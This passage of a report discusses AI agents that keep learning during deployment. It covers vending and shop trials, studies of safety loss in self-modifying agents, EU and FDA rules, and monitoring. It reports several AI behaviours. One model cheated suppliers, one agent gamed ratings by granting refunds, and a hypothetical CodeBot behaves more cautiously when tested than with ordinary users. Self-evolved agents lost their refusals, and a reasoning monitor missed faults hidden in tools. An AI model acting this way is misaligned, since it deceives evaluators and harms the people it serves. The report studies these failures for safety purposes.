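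Anthropic also added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as Claudius's chief executive. Discounts, the most persistent mistake of the first phase, then fell by about 80%, and free items fell by half. But Cash tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, both of which gave up the revenue entirely. Much of the generosity had moved from discounts to refunds and credits, so the fall in discounts alone would overstate how much the business had learned. Cash also denied more than 100 of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many. The two agents ran on the same underlying model, and Anthropic found that they shared many of the same blind spots.

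Anthropic also improved the prompts, and its staff were growing tired of pressing Claudius for deals, both of which could also have reduced the discounts. The report can't show how much the newer models, the records, the procedures and the customers each contributed, because the changes overlapped and Anthropic kept adjusting the system. To separate their effects, Anthropic would have had to run Sonnet 3.7 with the new tools and Sonnet 4.5 with the old ones, with similar customers.

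Vending-Bench 2, a simulation, comes closer to isolating the model. It gives each model $500 and a vending machine to run for a simulated year. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra finished with an average of $15,515 over six runs, Claude Opus 5 with $11,182 and the newer Opus 5.5 with $9,235. The model can make a large difference, but a newer one doesn't always do better. The balances also don't measure learning, because a model could earn more by cheating its suppliers without remembering anything better. GPT-6 Sol, which came second with $14,428, kept goods it hadn't paid for.

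### A manager that lost its own policy

Andon Labs has since put agents in charge of businesses that serve the public. One of them, Luna, runs Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco that sells books, candles and games. Luna uses Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is newer than the models used in either phase of Project Vend. Andon Labs gave Luna $100,000, a company card and internet access, and told it to open a shop and make a profit.

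Luna wrote an attendance policy for its staff and then lost track of it. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that one worker was late for 17 of 23 shifts. For months Luna gave warnings and arranged extra training but took no action over the worker's contract. Andon Labs eventually told it to search its memory for its own rules and assess whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna then recommended dismissal, which people at Andon Labs reviewed and carried out in August 2026.

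This is a clearer memory failure than the return of the discounts, because the policy was still in storage and Luna could find it when told to look. But nothing made Luna consult it when the worker was late again. A simple software rule, such as showing Luna the policy after every late arrival, might have fixed this without changing the weights.

In the prompt that jogged Luna's memory, Andon Labs also asked whether the worker should stay, which directed Luna's attention to a decision it had been avoiding. That question alone might have led Luna to recommend dismissal. Even if Luna had read its policy in the first month, it might still have preferred another warning, much as Claudius preferred to give discounts. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, said that a human boss would probably have dismissed the worker much sooner.

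### The café in Stockholm

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm managed by another agent, Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini. According to an Associated Press report published by PBS as *The barista is human* (2026), people brew coffee and serve customers while Mona oversees almost everything else, from hiring to inventory.

Mona handled much of the setup well, arranging electricity and internet, advertising for staff and obtaining a permit for outdoor seating. It was worse at ordering supplies. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) lists 3,000 rubber gloves and 6,000 napkins among Mona's purchases. It ordered too much bread on some days and ordered too late on others, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. By mid-May, the café had taken $5,700 in sales and spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget, some of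 it on setup.

Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed the limited context window, saying that when old orders drop out of it, Mona "completely forgets what she has ordered in the past". This could well explain why an agent would buy napkins it already had, and the remedy would be a purchase log that the software always shows it. But forgetting doesn't explain every bad order. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of the first week, when Mona bought 120 eggs for a café with no stove. When the staff said they couldn't cook them, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, and the staff explained that the eggs would probably explode. Mona also bought 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches, because fresh tomatoes were spoiling too fast.

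Mona responded to a consequence but drew the wrong lesson when it changed its tomato order because fresh tomatoes had gone bad. It lacked an understanding of what belongs in a sandwich, or a habit of asking the baristas before buying 22.5 kilograms of an ingredient, and perfect recall would not have supplied either.

The café was still losing money seven months after it opened. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, reports that the café makes fewer than ten sales on most days and that the cost of running the model often equals or exceeds the day's revenue. The losses are weak evidence about whether Mona learns, because a café with so few customers would struggle under any manager. Even if Mona stopped over-ordering months ago, the café could still be losing money.

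### Whether frozen weights were the cause

Frozen weights are only one possible reason an agent repeats a mistake at work. The table lists the likely causes of five mistakes from these trials, with a remedy for each that doesn't change the weights.

| Mistake | Likely cause | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Claudius sold metal cubes at a loss | It didn't check what they cost | Show the purchase price with every item |
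| Claudius brought back discounts | Eagerness to please, a lost decision or both | Have a person approve every price cut and refund |
| Luna didn't apply its attendance policy | It didn't search its memory | Show the policy after every late arrival |
| Mona over-ordered supplies | Past orders had left its context | Always show recent orders and current stock |
| Mona bought eggs for a café with no stove | It didn't check the kitchen equipment | Have a barista confirm new products |

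Anthropic tried the first remedy, and sales at a loss became less common, though other changes may have helped. It also tried a version of the second in which Seymour Cash, rather than a person, had to approve financial decisions, but Cash granted most of Claudius's requests for leniency. The other three are only suggestions. If remedies like these worked, a business could prevent the mistakes without changing the model's weights, but that would not show that the agent had learned. In most of them, a person notices the problem and builds a safeguard, as with the hook that tests every database migration.

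The discounts are the best argument for changing the weights. If Claude's training made it too eager to please, that tendency is in the weights, and a note has to counteract it in every conversation. Anthropic suggested that developers could eventually use reinforcement learning to reward sound business decisions and discourage selling at a loss. But better prompts also reduced the unwise discounts, so text in the context could weaken the tendency too.

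None of the trials included an agent that updated its weights as it worked, so they can't show how much difference that would make. Such an agent might have permanently stopped giving discounts after a few unprofitable weeks. It might also have learned to give more of them, since they presumably pleased the customers who got them, and the experiments on users' reactions show how training on approval can reward the wrong behavior.

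### What companies report

People who use AI at work often report that its mistakes return after they correct them. Gradient Flow's industry newsletter article *Continual Learning Is Arriving in Pieces* says that when a user corrects a deployed system, somebody patches the prompt and closes the support ticket, but the same kind of mistake eventually returns. The system may be no better on day 500 than on day one. This account resembles Patel's complaint about his podcast tools, but it is an observer's summary and gives no count of how often this happens.

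The article also counts more than 20 startups that are trying to turn such corrections into lasting improvements. They might turn a failure into a regression test (a test that catches an old fault if it returns), a corrected instruction or training data. Gradient Flow expects companies to first adopt the methods that don't change the model's weights, because they are cheaper and a person can inspect and reverse each change. The number of startups shows that investors and founders expect customers to pay for this, but it doesn't show that the products work.

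The best-known survey evidence comes from *The GenAI Divide* (2025), a report by NANDA, an MIT project that develops infrastructure for networks of AI agents. Its researchers reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects, interviewed representatives of 52 organisations and surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences. They concluded that the main barrier to wider use was that most systems didn't retain feedback, adapt to context or improve over time.

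The survey supports that conclusion only indirectly. Participants rated how often they met common barriers on a scale from 1 to 10. Unwillingness to adopt new tools ranked first, followed by concerns about the quality of the model's output. A manager can worry about quality because a model repeats its mistakes or makes new ones. The researchers relied on interviews to connect these worries to memory and feedback, but interviewees can report that a tool forgets their corrections without knowing whether the model, the notes or the company's setup is at fault.

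The sample is another weakness, because people who attend industry conferences may not be typical of business leaders. NANDA also has an interest in the kind of agents that the report recommends. The report's most famous figure, that 95% of organisations were getting no return from generative AI, is easy to misread. For tools built for a specific task, 20% of organisations had reached the pilot stage and 5% had reached production, so about a quarter of those that ran a pilot went on to use the tool. Many of the other organisations had never tried one.

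## Frozen weights in safety testing and regulation

An agent that learns from its mistakes by changing its weights is harder to test for safety. When the weights are fixed, people use the same version that testers examined. If that version gives a user instructions for a weapon, investigators can rerun the conversation on the same weights to look for the cause, though they may need several tries to reproduce the failure. If a new version turns out worse, the developer can restore the old one, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

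A model that learned every night could keep some of these advantages. If the developer saved each night's weights and recorded who used them, investigators could still reproduce a fault and the developer could still restore an earlier version. But unless the tests also ran every night, there would be no assurance that anyone had tested the model before people used it.

Freezing the weights also creates a safety risk. Suppose an assistant misstates the deadline for contesting an eviction. Even if one tenant complains, every copy will keep misleading others who ask the same question until the developer hears about the error and fixes it.

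### CodeBot after six months

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative uses an imaginary coding assistant called CodeBot to argue against learning during deployment. Before its release, testers find that CodeBot refuses to write malware, gives only limited help with known security holes and writes secure code by default. After release, its weights change whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. The test results could then go out of date in three ways.

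1. CodeBot talks to security researchers who have good reason to discuss attacks, and becomes better at attacks itself.
2. Users who object to a refusal often turn out to be legitimate, so CodeBot learns to give in when people object.
3. CodeBot learns to recognise the formal, systematic questions that testers ask and is more careful with them than with ordinary users.

Even without an attacker, a model can lose its safety training just as it can lose anything else it has learned, because both are stored in the same weights.

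These scenarios are hypothetical, and they aren't equally likely. The second is easy to believe because, in experiments, models trained on approval learned to please users at the expense of the truth. The third requires something that rewards caution during tests, and users' reactions to code suggestions don't obviously do that. The Initiative worries that a model might learn from the tests, but testers can prevent this by testing a copy with learning switched off.

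The Initiative also separates weights from memory. An operator can delete a stored document that causes harm, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights. That is a good reason to prefer memory when something needs repair, but an agent with frozen weights may still behave differently than it did in the tests.

### Unsafe habits without new weights

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, had a coding agent work through three rounds of software bugs and store the strategies it drew from them. The underlying model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, did not change. The agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code without the stored strategies and 54.4% with them in its context. The share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%, so the agent often failed to produce working harmful code even when it didn't refuse. Some of the change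 may come from having any long text about coding in the context, rather than from these particular strategies. Telling the agent to treat its memories only as references raised the refusal rate to 66.9%.

In another of their experiments, a customer-service agent dealt with simulated customers for 100 rounds, and the researchers gave it ten test queries after every ten rounds. It behaved steadily until round 60, when its safety collapsed. According to the logs, it had granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating, after which it treated refunds as a way to get high ratings. The agent had learned from consequences, but in a way that was bad for the shop. Ten queries are too few to measure well how large the collapse was, but an inspector who had approved the agent at round 50 would have had no warning of it.

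Even the order of steps matters. Shao and colleagues used software that rearranges an agent's workflow to improve its coding scores. It settled on making three separate attempts and then choosing among them, which looks harmless. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The researchers found that the choosing step sometimes preferred a more detailed and more harmful answer. Simple probability may also explain much of the fall. If each attempt has a 36.3% chance of being a refusal and the last step always prefers an answer to a refusal, the agent refuses only when all three attempts do:

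*0.363 × 0.363 × 0.363 = 0.048, or 4.8%*

This is a rough check, because real attempts at the same request aren't independent.

*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that could change themselves with copies that couldn't. The agents were personal assistants with access to a fictional user's emails, calendar, health records and finances. After feedback on ordinary tasks, an agent could edit its standing instructions, memory handling or tools, depending on the experiment. One agent wrote a tool that removed sensitive details only when asked, though it should have removed them by default.

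The agents that had changed themselves failed 316 of 720 safety tests, and the unchanged copies failed none. That comparison exaggerates the difference, because the researchers rewrote each test up to five times in search of a version that the changed agent would fail and the unchanged one would pass. A fairer comparison counts all the versions they tried, of which the changed agents failed 32% and the unchanged ones 24%, though the search still skewed the results towards failures by the changed agents. The changes also made the agents more useful, raising the share of the 720 tasks they completed from 35.7% to 47.2%.

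So the Initiative's argument applies to memory as well as weights. Anyone who tests an agent with an empty memory, then releases it with a memory that fills up as the agent is used, has the same problem as CodeBot's testers.

### Harmless training data and weaker refusals

Updating a model's weights can weaken safety even when nobody trains it on anything harmful. Shao and colleagues examined models that had trained on coding problems they invented themselves, and safety scores had fallen in every one. The researchers repeated the training with two models, testing them every 10 steps for 200 steps. Safety declined gradually, whereas with memory it had dropped suddenly. Some of the models in the study were base models, which usually have little safety training to lose, but a model already trained as an assistant also became less safe after practising on planning tasks it had generated.

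The closest case to the kind of learning Sutton wants is a computer-use agent that focused its training on its own recent failures. After the training, it carried out the kinds of harmful instructions it had previously refused and clicked on phishing websites it had previously avoided. Extra safety training only partly reverses such changes. It raised one self-trained model's share of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below the share before self-training.

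Ordinary fine-tuning has the same effect. In *Unforgotten Safety* (2025), Llama 2 and Mistral models with 7 billion weights became easier to prompt into giving harmful answers after training on school maths, sentiment classification or code. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) cites evidence that examples with lists, bullet points or mathematical formats tend to weaken safety the most. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) points out that a filter for toxic text won't flag an example for being a list. Developers therefore can't make updates safe just by screening the training data, and have to test the updated model. These experiments used much smaller models or short training periods, so it is unknown how far a large commercial model would drift under daily updates.

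### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act covers both systems that keep learning after deployment and systems whose weights are frozen. Article 3 defines an AI system as one that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", as quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 43*, so adaptiveness is optional. The specific rules on continued learning apply only to high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, and usually wouldn't apply to an ordinary coding assistant.

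Article 15 requires developers of learning systems to eliminate or reduce "as far as possible" the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs (European Commission, *Article 15*). The appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* gives the example of a hiring system biased against one group. If the company retrains the system on its own hiring decisions, the bias can grow. The rule fits that case well, but whether it covers CodeBot is less clear, because CodeBot's refusals could weaken without any bias against anyone.

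Article 43 requires a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements, and a new assessment after any "substantial modification". The European Commission's *Article 43* page sets out an exception for systems that keep learning. A change doesn't count as substantial if the provider had already determined it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation.

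Frequent checkpoints could fit within this exception, because it sets no limit on how often a system may change. The provider of a hiring system might document that it will retrain the system every week on new applications and keep the error rate below a stated level for every group. Separate versions for each employer could also qualify. An agent that may learn anything is harder to fit in, because nobody can list beforehand what it will learn. The provider could instead promise limits on the agent's behaviour, but it is unclear from the article whether that would be enough. The article refers to changes to the system and its performance, not to weights, so a growing memory seems to come under the same rule.

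When a change falls outside the exception, the provider carries out the assessment itself for most of the listed high-risk uses other than biometrics. An outside body doesn't have to approve each new version of a hiring system, for example.

Most of this is not yet in force. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), often called the Digital Omnibus, postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 15. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws. The amendment left Article 43's exception for learning systems unchanged.

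Systems already on the market by those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The amendment doesn't specify whether a year of learning counts as a significant design change. A provider could avoid the question by keeping its system frozen, so the exemption gives some companies a reason not to let their products learn.

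### Medical devices in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more detailed procedure. A manufacturer normally needs new permission for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since a law of 2022, it can ask the FDA to approve a plan for future changes along with the device, and then make those changes without asking again. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends three parts:

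- a description of the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, with pass marks set in advance
- an assessment of their benefits and risks.

The FDA's 2025 version keeps all three. For a program that looks for skin cancer in photographs, the plan might allow the manufacturer to release versions retrained on pictures from more clinics, provided that each one detects at least a stated share of cancers in every age group and skin tone. The recommendations aren't binding, but an approved plan is. A manufacturer that departs from it is generally selling an "adulterated and misbranded" device, which the FDA can seize.

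The guidance explicitly includes changes that software makes automatically, which the FDA calls "continuous learning". The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) explains that a plan should state whether changes are automatic or manual, whether they apply everywhere or only locally, and how often they may happen. A plan could therefore, in principle, allow frequent checkpoints and a separate version for each hospital, but each one would have to pass the agreed tests, and a small hospital may not have enough confirmed cases to test its own version properly. Versions for single patients would be even harder to test. Changes must also be specific, limited and verifiable, so a plan cannot give software general permission to learn from experience.

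Manufacturers have mostly used the procedure for more modest changes. Healthcare Dive reports that in November 2024 the FDA's Jessica Paulsen said the agency had approved change plans for several types of application but had not yet authorised any adaptive AI device.

### Checking a system that keeps changing

The most direct safeguard is to test every checkpoint, much as Cursor does for Composer's coding performance. But comparing each checkpoint only with the previous one can miss a gradual loss. Suppose the test allows each new checkpoint to refuse 0.1 percentage points fewer harmful requests than the one before. With a release every five hours, the model could lose 3.3 points in a week while passing every test. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes a drift bound, which would catch this loss by limiting how far a model may move from the version originally evaluated and requiring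 a new evaluation if it goes further. The tests also have to be large. In a set of 200 harmful requests, a fall in refusals from 99% to 98% means four failures instead of two, which could easily be chance.

Another approach, suggested by the Initiative, is to keep safety behaviour in stable components and let only the others learn. This may be less secure for weights than it sounds, because new adapters can interfere with frozen ones, as O'Neill and colleagues found, and could interfere with refusals in the same way. The separation is easier to enforce outside the model, where an operator can let an agent write notes but lock its safety instructions and require a person to approve new tools. Das and colleagues' results support particular care with tools. Agents that had changed their tools failed 56% of the safety tests, compared with 39% for agents that had changed their instructions and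 37% for those that had changed their memory.

Operators can also monitor the agent as it works. Das and colleagues built a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning before its answer goes out. It stopped 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90% of the harm from changed instructions or memory but only 55% of the harm from changed tools, because the reasoning can look harmless when the fault is inside the tool. The Initiative would like to check directly whether the parts of the network that produce refusals survive each weight update, but it says mature methods for this don't exist.

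Logs and saved versions help when the other safeguards fail. Shao and colleagues could trace the customer-service agent's collapse to one refund because they had a record of every round. An operator with a copy of the memory from round 50 could restore it, leave out the bad lesson and add back the useful notes from later rounds. Restoring an old checkpoint of the weights is cruder because it discards everything the model has learned since. If every user had separate weights, the operator would need a history for each set and a way to notice which one had gone wrong. Neither method would recover the refunds the agent had already paid.
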